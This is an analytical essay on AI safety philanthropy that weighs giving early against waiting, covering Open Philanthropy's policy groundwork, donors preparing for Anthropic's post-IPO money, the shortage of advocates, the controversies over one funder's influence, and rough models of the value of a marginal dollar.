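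As evidence, Berger cited the Center for AI Safety, a grantee whose statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority made headlines around the world. He said other grantees had contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order.

It is easy to believe that prepared people existed, because the grants have dates and the organisations have staff, but the claim about speed is much harder to support. Berger was judging his own organisation's record, in a post that also explained why it hoped to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks. He offered no comparison, such as a country without these grantees or another technology that alarmed the public just as suddenly. For Nunn-Lugar, the failed bill provides at least some comparison.

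ChatGPT alone might have made politicians hurry. China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months before the US executive order, so a government could move fast without a network of American grantees. China's political system makes it a poor stand-in for the US, but testing Berger's claim requires either a comparison of this kind or a careful history of who drafted each policy. Moving faster is only good if the policy is good, and Open Philanthropy was openly unsure about that in 2020.

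Open Philanthropy's critics give Berger some support. He acknowledged that people had accused it of having too much influence on the debate. Because they had no wish to flatter it, their complaint is some evidence that the influence was real, but it is weak evidence because people who dislike a funder may also exaggerate its power. Even if they were right, influence on the debate doesn't show that the funder made laws arrive sooner.

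An admission in the same post is more convincing than the praise. Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold, while the staff working on them only doubled. Berger said this left it without enough people to take up all the opportunities that came with the new interest in AI. If the richest funder in the field, with eight years of experience, had too few grantmakers when the policy window opened, a donor who had waited and started from nothing in 2023 would presumably have had a harder time, unless they were content to copy somebody else's grants.

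### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

For the same reason, some donors now want to hurry. This time they are preparing for a large influx of money, which they expect from shareholders in AI companies, above all Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman considers a donor with $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. The donor could split the money evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if given this year, but by only 1% if given next year. If each percentage increase does about the same amount of good, that $100,000 does roughly nine times as much good this year.

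So far this is ordinary diminishing returns. But Kaufman especially favoured gifts that would help organisations prepare to use more money later, because he had found in running his own project that programmes take time to grow. In his example, an early $100,000 gift pays for itself if it helps the charity spend its next $10 million 1% better.

Kaufman and his wife, Julia, had given away half their income since 2014. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he reported that they gave 81%, or $142,488, in 2025, taking $72,000 from their ordinary savings. He wished they had given more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and he did not want to miss a similar chance again. By then, however, he was giving this much mainly because he expected AI to transform the world very soon and wanted to influence how it went, and preparing for new donors had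 become a secondary reason.

He also argued that the savings would do the family little good, because they matter only if the world stays fairly normal, which he thought increasingly unlikely. If AI goes very badly, they will be mostly useless, and if it goes very well, nobody will need them. This is a good reason to give away money saved for yourself, but it applies much less to a waiting donor, whose savings were always meant for charity. MacAskill, in his exchange with Manifund, expects charitable money to remain useful after AI transforms the economy.

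Kaufman listed several ways his plan could go wrong, including that Anthropic might fail or take a long time to go public. Neither has happened so far. When he wrote, the median forecast on a prediction market was that Anthropic would go public in June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November, seven months ahead of that forecast, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

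The filing described a pledge by the seven founders to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the price of the public sale. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledges are not legally binding and that the founders have not decided when to give, how much or to whom. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, which Anthropic will match with about $53 billion.

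Very little of this money is available yet. Most holders must wait up to 180 days after the sale, until mid-May 2027 at the latest, and the founders must wait up to a year for some of their shares. Money that employees put into donor-advised funds could take even longer to reach charities, because these charitable accounts have no deadline for paying out. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Soskis, interviewed for the same story, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier tech fortunes did, but says that few tech executives have managed to "empty the safe".

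These delays make gifts from people with cash more valuable for a few months. But if it takes years to train people and earn trust, a donor who gives in December 2026 cannot prepare much by May. Early gifts can still pay for hiring, writing plans and starting organisations. The new money will probably take years to spend, so the preparation need not be finished when the first shares become available.

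Some AI safety advocates make a broader case for giving early. New foundations will at first choose from existing organisations, so whoever starts one now has a say in what gets millions later. Large funders often take months to decide and avoid projects that might embarrass them. Small donors can also supply kinds of money that the wave of new funding may not include, such as 501(c)(4) money for lobbying, or money from outside the AI industry for its watchdogs. An evaluator that depends on wealth from AI companies will have trouble persuading anyone that it is independent. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, so some industry money is already paying for policy work.

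The weak point is the assumption that the new donors will want to fund AI safety. Kaufman said that Anthropic's employees might prefer other causes, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking their donations. The field has planned around expected money before. Open Philanthropy once predicted that the FTX Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and Berger describes grantees who made decisions based on promised money that never arrived or that they had to give back. An organisation that hires in expectation of new donations may have to dismiss people if the money doesn't come.

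### Why not let somebody else pay?

Even if the groundwork argument is entirely right, a waiting donor can reply that other people have paid for the groundwork, so it makes sense to save now and use that groundwork later. This is a good reply for a single donor. Open Philanthropy was going to fund GovAI and CSET whether or not someone with $1 million joined in, and that person's money might well have done more in 2023.

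To see where it fails, imagine ten donors with $1 million each, who can give either before a policy window opens or after. Suppose that early gifts pay for experts, late gifts pay for campaigns, and neither is any use without the other, so that the good they do is the number of early gifts multiplied by the number of late ones. If nine donors have given early, the tenth should certainly wait:

9 × 1 = 9, compared with 10 × 0 = 0.

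But if all ten donors follow this advice, they achieve 0 × 10 = 0. They get the best result, 5 × 5 = 25, when half of them give early. The formula exaggerates, since late money would have bought something in 2023 even without any groundwork, but it shows why the right choice for one donor depends on what the others do.

Donors who wanted the same things and told each other their plans could agree on who goes first, but coordination is harder when their goals differ. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, described this problem in 2014 in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. In its example, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill the same charity's funding gap. If either learns that the other will fill it, they can give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. *Philanthropic coordination* describes how both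 donors can end up giving to their second choices, each assuming the other will fund the favourite, which then gets nothing.

Early policy research is easy to neglect because it benefits every later donor, including those who disagree about what to do with it, and nobody can charge them for using it.

Differences in patience among donors may keep a field from being left with nothing while everyone waits. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same public good but put different weights on the future. In the simplest versions, the more patient funders spend nothing early and the less patient ones spend nothing later. The least patient donors therefore decide how much groundwork gets done, and in AI safety before 2022 those donors were mostly one foundation and a few rich individuals. If Open Philanthropy had also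 waited, other patient donors would have had far less groundwork to use.

GiveWell's remedies were to split the cost or have the biggest donor commit first. Good Ventures announced its grants before the December giving season, which kept smaller donors from waiting to see what it would do and let them know that their own gifts made a difference. Donors separated by several years need other arrangements. A large funder could repay the people who started the projects it later takes over. Or an Anthropic employee who cannot yet sell shares could ask someone with cash to support AI safety now, and promise to give to that person's preferred cause in 2027. That promise depends on the employee keeping their word and on the share price, which fell from $97.17 to $87.64 in the two trading days after the first.

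## The case that donors largely missed the window

Perhaps nobody's money did a lot of good once politicians took an interest in AI, although the arguments for waiting and for giving early both assume that somebody's did. Congress passed one AI bill in 2023, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 the following year. If donors largely missed their chance, the year they gave mattered less than what they funded.

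People who take this view disagree about what went wrong. Some think donors funded too little advocacy. Others think safety advocates pushed too hard, or that one funder gained more influence over AI policy than anyone outside its circle would accept.

### Too many researchers, too few advocates

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. In 2025, when the group was about to run out of money, he published a series of forum posts arguing that donors kept funding research when lawmakers needed drafted bills and people who would come back repeatedly to explain them.

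He used public staff pages and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that the US had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out government employees, most professors and people working on technical safety. He also left out his own staff of ten because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

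Green-Lowe thought there should be more advocates than researchers, and compared research to surveying on a building site. A crew of 1,000 can easily spare someone to survey full-time, but if only two people are building the houses, both should be hammering. He sorted work by how many steps it is from a change in the law. Lobbying a legislator is one step away, drafting a bill is two, and commenting on someone else's proposal is three. Papers that review AI risks in general are at least four steps away, and he thought the field produced far too many of them.

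His best evidence comes from senators who already wanted to act and so probably didn't need another paper on the nature of AI risk. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for regulating AI in September 2023, but by the time Green-Lowe wrote, they had not published a bill based on it. Mitt Romney and three colleagues released their two-page framework in April 2024 and turned it into a bill only in December, a few weeks before that Congress ended.

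Other offices lacked basic information. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, Green-Lowe met with at least five that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. His group was also the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million developing ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, since a terrorist might use the DNA to make a weapon designed with AI. Endorsing a bill takes very little effort, so the lack of other endorsers suggests that few people were doing this sort of work.

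Kingdon's theory somewhat supports the complaint, because a research paper is only the beginning of a workable proposal. Donors may have funded early research without funding the work of turning it into proposals that politicians could use.

Green-Lowe also offered a rough formula, in which the value of governance work is the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy. This resembles the earlier example of ten donors, and it supports him less than he might like. Suppose that quality and power each rise in proportion to the number of people working on them. His 258.25 workers would then achieve most if they split evenly:

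129.125 × 129.125 ≈ 16,673, compared with 202.5 × 55.75 ≈ 11,289.

The actual split achieves about two-thirds of the maximum. That is a serious loss, but the formula does not justify having more advocates than researchers. Green-Lowe's argument for that depends on his further claim that researchers had already finished the basic work, leaving a stock of good ideas that nobody was promoting.

He suspected that grantmakers fund what they know. At five large AI safety funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political experience. Tax law is another possible explanation, because much of the available money was in charitable foundations that could not pay for unlimited lobbying. A former colleague of his guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or roughly $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%.

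### What more advocates could have achieved

Advocates need something convincing to say, and research often provides it. In 2023 the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and wanted regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that being scared was not enough and that he wanted to know which specific danger a law would prevent before legislating. However, Politico's report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, attributes lawmakers' cooler tone partly to lobbying by technology companies, so more people arguing the other side might have helped too.

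Researchers also lobby. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) described an email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, with a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. That was in April 2023, when Green-Lowe says such proposals were missing, but Green-Lowe's method would count Alstott as a researcher.

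Green-Lowe anticipated part of this objection. He calculated that there would still be almost three researchers per advocate even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional. But an average is a poor measure of influence, because one scientist with a trusted employer and 40 contacts in Congress may achieve more than several unknown lobbyists.

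More advocacy might also have produced bills before they had enough support to pass. Anton Leicht worried that if even California rejected a fairly minimal safety bill, politicians elsewhere would conclude that the case for one was weak. Green-Lowe replied that people who warn of catastrophe for years without proposing a law look insincere, and that they can only learn to lobby by doing it. Leicht's worry seems more serious for a prominent bill that companies will fight than for a $5 million programme on DNA orders.

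Green-Lowe's group held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to accept edits to their bills, but none of those bills became law. He reasonably blames an unusually unproductive Congress. If Congress was passing almost nothing, though, hiring more lobbyists in 2023 might not have changed much. The benefit would have had to come later, through relationships that lasted until Congress was ready to act.

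A rejected application also doesn't show that a funder dislikes advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Green-Lowe's group, and some people who knew the funders blamed the group's money troubles mainly on its own mistakes, such as hiring too fast. Green-Lowe had an obvious stake in the argument, and he counted people in 2025, so his count is only indirect evidence of who was working in 2023.

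Still, Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder, appears to have moved in his direction. It hired a specialist in government in April 2025. Its undated job advertisement, *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, also sought people for its "policy engagement and advocacy work", some of whom would direct $10 million to $30 million. Open Philanthropy may have recognised a gap, or found lobbying more useful once companies had organised against regulation.

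### One funder's influence

Critics in Washington had complained of nearly the opposite problem in 2023. On 13 October, 17 days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government, and nearly $3 million of it had paid for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

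Bordelon also listed $97 million in grants to CSET and more than $15 million to RAND in the spring of 2023 alone. Open Philanthropy considered this funding groundwork, but it looked to critics as if one very rich couple was choosing the experts Congress would hear.

Some of those critics wanted strict AI laws themselves. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licences for advanced AI would protect the companies already in the lead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would act on AI only once before losing interest. In his view, safety donors were using up a policy window that people with more immediate concerns also needed.

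Bordelon also focused on conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a stake.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated anyone involved and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Self-interest doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour well, at least on licensing, which its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed in June 2023. But an apparent conflict of interest can damage trust even if nobody acts on it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake,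 reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Levine also said that Open Philanthropy funded many people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not select fellows for their belief in long-term AI risks or assign them to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 is less clear-cut. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. In March 2024 Berger welcomed hard questions about the organisation's influence and wrote that its grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely such risks are and what to do about them.

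This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy was buying a single opinion, but a weaker one to the complaint about concentration, because people who disagree with each other can still depend on the same funder. Open Philanthropy has more or less conceded this, writing that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence and that such groups benefit from having varied funders. So in 2023 a dollar from an unconnected donor may have been worth more to a think tank than another dollar from Open Philanthropy.

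Fortune (2023) repeated the complaint within days and called the influence covert. In December, DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised another Politico report about RAND's work on the order. By the second half of 2024, the complaint had reached the Senate Commerce Committee, whose senior Republican, Ted Cruz, demanded information about RAND's role and linked it to alleged censorship of social media. Academics had worried that safety advocates would shield big technology companies, but Cruz attacked the order as government overreach.

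Much of this anger was about secrecy. Venkatasubramanian called the influence "kind of hidden", and the former congressman David Skaggs wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Even Green-Lowe partly agreed. He thought safety groups were wrong to present themselves as ordinary think tanks, because politicians who saw through it would have no reason to trust them. Donors could have answered both complaints by paying for more lobbying and doing it openly.

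### Whether advocates overstepped

Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote in March 2025 that politicians had shown less appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023 and that a well-organised lobby had formed against regulation (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). He asked whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had contributed to the backlash, and whether advocates could have prepared better for it.

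Berger's main example was the original version of SB 1047, which he thought had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. He also regretted the hostility of open-source advocates, who want developers to be free to publish their models. Critics said the bill should have regulated how people used models, not the models themselves. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reported that more than a hundred start-ups had signed letters against it. Sunny Gandhi, whose youth group Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. That suggests poor preparation. But the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considered it a "light touch", so its supporters would be unlikely to agree that they had asked for too much.

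A lobby would probably have formed no matter how carefully advocates behaved. The campaign against strict rules included IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which all had a lot of money at stake. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs even without an AI safety bill to fight. He argued that people blame a bill for creating opposition because they don't notice the opponents until there is a bill to oppose. Berger also thought rising economic stakes explained some of what happened, although he had not predicted its scale.

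Commercial interest explains Meta's lobbying much better than it explains Raji's criticism. Academics who wanted to restrain technology companies were potential allies, and so were some open-source developers who distrusted OpenAI. Safety advocates might have kept more of them neutral by giving present harms more attention or showing them early drafts. Whether this would have worked is uncertain, because some of them thought the catastrophic risks were science fiction.

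### How to tell the explanations apart

If donors funded too little advocacy, we would expect good proposals to have failed mainly because nobody drafted or promoted them. If advocates overstepped, the failed proposals should have had energetic supporters who provoked new opponents. If a backlash was coming anyway, companies should have fought equally costly laws that safety groups had no part in.

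| Evidence to look for | Too little advocacy | Advocates overstepped | Backlash was coming anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where opposition is strongest | No clear pattern, but it wins where advocates are absent | Where advocates demand most or hide their funding | Where companies have most to lose |
| AI laws without safety groups behind them | Struggle for lack of support | Meet milder opposition | Meet equal opposition if they cost as much |
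| Effect of more advocacy money | More bills pass | Little gain unless demands become narrower | Little gain unless it can match industry's spending |

A later case shows how hard these predictions are to apply. At the end of September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety law by the same state senator. *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (Kleinman, 2025) welcomed the law on behalf of the Future of Life Institute as a sign of growing demand for regulation. SB 53's passage is consistent with blaming earlier failures on either weak advocacy or overreach, because advocates had another year to organise and the new bill demanded less. Comparing similar bills in states with and without paid advocates would be a better test.

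## Whether a dollar bought more after ChatGPT than before

A donor in 2023 may have had better options than a donor in 2019, even if they chose badly. Open Philanthropy thought its options had improved. In March 2024, Berger wrote that, on balance, the events of the previous two years had strengthened the case for spending more on global catastrophic risks, provided the organization could find good enough grants.

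Only some of those events were related to ChatGPT. Politicians became more willing to act on AI, but FTX also went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy's assets fell, and the number of projects worth funding had been growing for years. If a marginal dollar did more good in 2023 because politicians were listening, that supports saving for policy windows. If it did more good because another funder had collapsed, donors with savings were lucky, and the same could have happened in a year when no politician was interested in AI.

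Nobody has measured what a dollar bought in either period. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms these donors fear lie in the future, which limits what anyone can learn about which strategies work. Most of the evidence is therefore funders' own judgement of their grants.

### What FTX's collapse did for other donors

Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes that the returns to grantmaking are roughly logarithmic. On this assumption, each doubling of a field's funding does about the same amount of good, so going from $50 million to $100 million a year achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If a field spends S, and K stands for how much there is worth funding, the total good is K × ln S, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more dollar then does good in proportion to

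K ÷ S.

If S falls by 1%, the next dollar does about 1% more good, and if S halves, it does twice as much. The formula assumes that donors fund the best projects first, so a field with less money has better projects left to fund.

Berger applied this rule to the loss of FTX's Future Fund, which cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. The value of a marginal dollar should therefore have more than doubled, and would have done so even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

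Each dollar went further only for donors who still had money to give, and the field as a whole was worse off. By the same formula, halving a field's money reduces the good it does by K × ln 2, or about 0.69K.

Before FTX collapsed, for example, Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, to host workshops and conferences on catastrophic risks. Berger explained that FTX's huge commitments had made money look plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's standard for grants. After the collapse, the purchase would no longer have qualified, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. A donor who kept their money out of the field in early 2022 and funded a good research group in 2023 instead would have done well, but mostly because FTX collapsed.

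The size of this gain depends on when the donor started waiting. People expected a great deal of FTX money in 2022 and none in 2023. But the FTX fortune didn't exist in early 2019, so its rise and fall more or less cancel out for a donor who passed up a grant then and gave in 2023 instead, and that donor shouldn't count the doubling at all.

The logarithmic rule is also a default assumption. It treats different donors' money as interchangeable, which fits separate research projects better than a political campaign. A campaign that needs $5 million may achieve nothing with $2.5 million. In that case, losing a big donor makes everyone else's money less useful. FTX's collapse also damaged some organisations that might otherwise have given later donors something better to fund.

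Open Philanthropy's own losses probably mattered less. Its available assets fell by about half over 2022 but had recovered half of that loss by March 2024, which left them about a quarter below their level at the end of 2021. If its AI safety spending had fallen in proportion, then under the rule a marginal dollar would be worth about a third more than before (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33).

But Berger expected most of the cuts to fall on global health. Grants in that area cluster around Open Philanthropy's minimum standard, so a small increase rules out many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more, and the best are so far above the standard that they still qualify after it rises. Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the standard for global health and reduced its support for GiveWell's recommended charities, but it still planned to spend more on catastrophic risks.

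### What AI progress and political attention added

ChatGPT's own contribution is the hardest to quantify. Berger argued that AI risk had become more tractable, citing new legislation, international meetings, new government safety institutes and a wider range of policies that people considered possible. He did not estimate how much more a dollar could achieve as a result.

Political interest also brought in public money. The UK's £100 million for its taskforce was more than the three best-known AI safety funders together gave in 2023. If a government pays for work that donors would have funded, a donor's dollar is less valuable under the logarithmic rule. But governments also need things that donors can supply. For example, Open Philanthropy supported the development of Cybench, a test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. National AI safety institutes, none of which existed in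 2019, adopted it.

A dollar given to technical research achieved more because models had improved, and politicians had little to do with it. In March 2025 Berger wrote that the returns to this research were rising because AI systems had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions that had long been theoretical. Open Philanthropy had committed about $50 million to technical projects in 2024, but he now thought it had moved too slowly, partly because earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results.

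The field's largest funder admitted that its early money had bought less than it hoped, which is some of the clearest evidence that donors could do better by waiting. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by early 2025 progress was limited mainly by a shortage of money and talent, and no longer by a shortage of useful approaches. A donor who had saved until then would have been right to wait before funding AI research, but would have missed the policy window of 2023 and 2024.

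Berger estimated in 2024 that the opportunities above Open Philanthropy's standard had also grown, by around 50% a year over the previous few years. He credited this to growth in the number of people working on catastrophic risks, and said the growth might be slowing. The estimate covers pandemics as well as AI, and he didn't say whether it counts grants or dollars. Much of the growth came before ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't show a jump after its release.

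More opportunities do not necessarily make the next dollar more valuable, because other donors may fund them first. What the 50% figure implies about the value of a dollar therefore also depends on how fast giving grew.

### How much money there was

The early estimates of total giving are rough. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* came out on 1 February 2017, so the $9 million usually quoted for that year must be largely a forecast. The figures for 2019 to 2023 in the table come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which was last updated in January 2025. The first figure for 2024 is the sum of estimates that a reader posted in the discussion beneath that overview.

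Two sources are better for recent years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists giving by 13 funders, and the table adds up their figures.

| Year | Total for several funders, or for the field | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving's own count |
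|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | – |
| 2019 | $40 million | – |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | – |
| 2023 | $80 million (three funders) | – |
| 2024 | $81 million (the same three) | $168 million |
| 2025 | $566 million (eight funders) | $351 million |
| 2026, expected | $1.85 billion (13 funders) | over $1 billion |

The figures in the middle column don't all measure the same thing. The increase from $81 million to $566 million comes partly from counting more funders and partly from counting more kinds of work. The reader put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving for 2024 at $63.6 million, but Open Philanthropy later reported $168 million. The reader's total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year was $19.86 million across all causes, less than half the $41 million the fund's website now shows.

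Recent totals are also uncertain. Manifund warns that some money appears twice, for instance when one funder gives to another that makes its own grants. Its 2026 figures include plans that may change, and up to $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that also funds animal welfare. But Coefficient Giving's public grants database omits some of its largest gifts, including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation.

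None of these totals separates out policy work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* tracks governance money separately and shows it rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But RAND alone received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, which would leave less than $3.4 million for everyone else, so the dataset must be missing a good deal. Because the 2018 figure is so small, a few missing grants could drastically change the apparent 46-fold increase.

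The comparisons that use the same definition in both years are more informative. The three funders' total was flat from 2023 to 2024, according to the reader's figures. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that recorded giving to longtermist causes fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. Private giving apparently did not surge along with political interest. It surged later, when Coefficient Giving's commitments rose about sixfold in two years.

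Combining these changes with Berger's two rules of thumb gives a rough history of the marginal dollar's value. Suppose that opportunities grew by 50% a year throughout and that a dollar's value is proportional to opportunities divided by giving.

| Period | Opportunities | Giving | Value of a marginal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | × 3.4 | × 7 (Open Philanthropy, all catastrophic risks) | × 0.5 |
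| 2022–2024 | × 2.25 | × 0.87 (longtermist causes) | × 2.6 |
| 2024–2026 | × 2.25 | × 6 (Coefficient Giving, AI safety) | × 0.4 |

On these figures, a dollar bought the most around 2024. A donor who waited from 2022 until then gained 160%, but one who waited from 2019 gained only about 25%, because what a dollar could buy fell before 2022.

These numbers are very rough. Each row measures giving differently, and growth in opportunities may have slowed. The formula also leaves out any change in how much good each project could do, including the effect of political attention, which a donor saving for a policy window would be hoping for. Still, the table makes it hard to believe that a dollar simply became more valuable every year.

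A dollar may lose more value soon. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the public sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to nearly $40 billion. If a twentieth of this spending went to AI safety, it would add $2 billion a year, more than doubling the total expected for 2026. The logarithmic rule would then cut the value of a dollar roughly in half, unless there was also much more to fund.

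### What smaller donors could find

Outside donors' money may have gone further at the margin than Open Philanthropy's own. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it could typically offer them opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". This figure compares donors in the same year, and there is no matching estimate for 2019, so it doesn't show whether a dollar bought more after ChatGPT than before.

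Some of the advantage exists because Good Ventures declines to fund certain work, such as that of some conservative groups on AI policy. Some comes from organisations that want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their budget. If such a group is at its limit, $1 from someone else lets it accept about $1 more from Good Ventures. An outside donor in 2019 might have had similar or greater advantages. Open Philanthropy was also recruiting donors when it made the claim, and offered advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year.

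In the same document, Open Philanthropy also wrote that there were "many more concrete opportunities to make a difference now than in the recent past", thanks to better AI tools, more qualified researchers and greater political appetite for advocacy. It did not estimate how much more a dollar could do.

Smaller funds were short of money in 2023, which may suggest that a dollar bought more after ChatGPT but doesn't settle the question. Donations to the Long-Term Future Fund had declined over the previous year, and *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put its funding gap at $450,000 a month. The fund appealed for donations in August. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* it published made-up but representative grants to show donors which projects it could support at different levels of funding.

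The worst of the shortage did not last long. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million including matching money from Open Philanthropy. Linch (2023), writing for the fund, no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more. So a donor with $1 million ready in August could have filled a gap, but a second or third such donor would have achieved less.

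Matching also makes gifts look more powerful than they are. Each dollar given to the Long-Term Future Fund brought in two from Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy explained in *EA Funds organisational update* that it would otherwise probably have spent the money on other longtermist grants. The donor therefore moved $2 from those grants to the fund, which did more good only to the extent that the fund's projects were better. Other donors had used up the $3.5 million on offer for the fund by 21 December, according to a later addition to the update.

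This shortage is weak evidence about policy. The fund's outgoing managers blamed its 2026 closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. A donor who wanted to help pass a bill in 2023 would have had to give elsewhere.

Outside donors had a clearer opening in technical research, where a donor who had waited to give could have filled a gap left by Open Philanthropy. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund started in 2023 to make quick grants where timing mattered, and has made more than 150 since September of that year. Open Philanthropy later said it was glad the fund had been supporting technical work while Open Philanthropy itself was slow to do so.

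### When giving early would have been better

Giving early could still have been the better choice even if a late dollar bought more, because early gifts can make later gifts more effective. This is the groundwork argument applied to money, and an example with invented numbers shows how large the effect has to be for that to be true.

Suppose that a dollar given early does 1 unit of good and a dollar given late does 2. Suppose also that money grows by a factor of 1.3 while the donor waits. Giving $1 million early then does 1 million units of good directly, and waiting does

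1.3 × 2 = 2.6 million units.

Waiting is ahead by 1.6 million. Now suppose that donors later spend $400 million between them, doing 800 million units of good. If the early $1 million makes all that later spending 0.2% more effective, it adds

0.002 × 800 million = 1.6 million units,

and the two choices are equal. To break even, the early gift has to raise the value of a later dollar from 2 units to 2.004.

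In general, if waiting multiplies money by g, a late dollar does v times as much good as an early one, and later spending is S million dollars, the break-even increase per early $1 million is (gv − 1) ÷ (vS). Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input changed | Break-even increase per early $1 million |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| A late dollar does 1.5 units of good | 0.16% |
| A late dollar does 10 units of good | 0.3% |
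| Money does not grow while the donor waits | 0.125% |
| Money grows tenfold | 2.4% |
| Donors later spend $40 million | 2% |
| Donors later spend $4 billion | 0.02% |

The break-even increase depends little on how much more good a late dollar does than an early one. Even if a late dollar did a million times as much good, the increase would stay below 0.33%, because the early gift would also improve spending that was a million times as valuable. Investment growth matters a lot only at the extreme rates that MacAskill hopes for. The benefit of an early gift grows in direct proportion to the amount spent later, so early giving looks best when a lot of later spending is expected.

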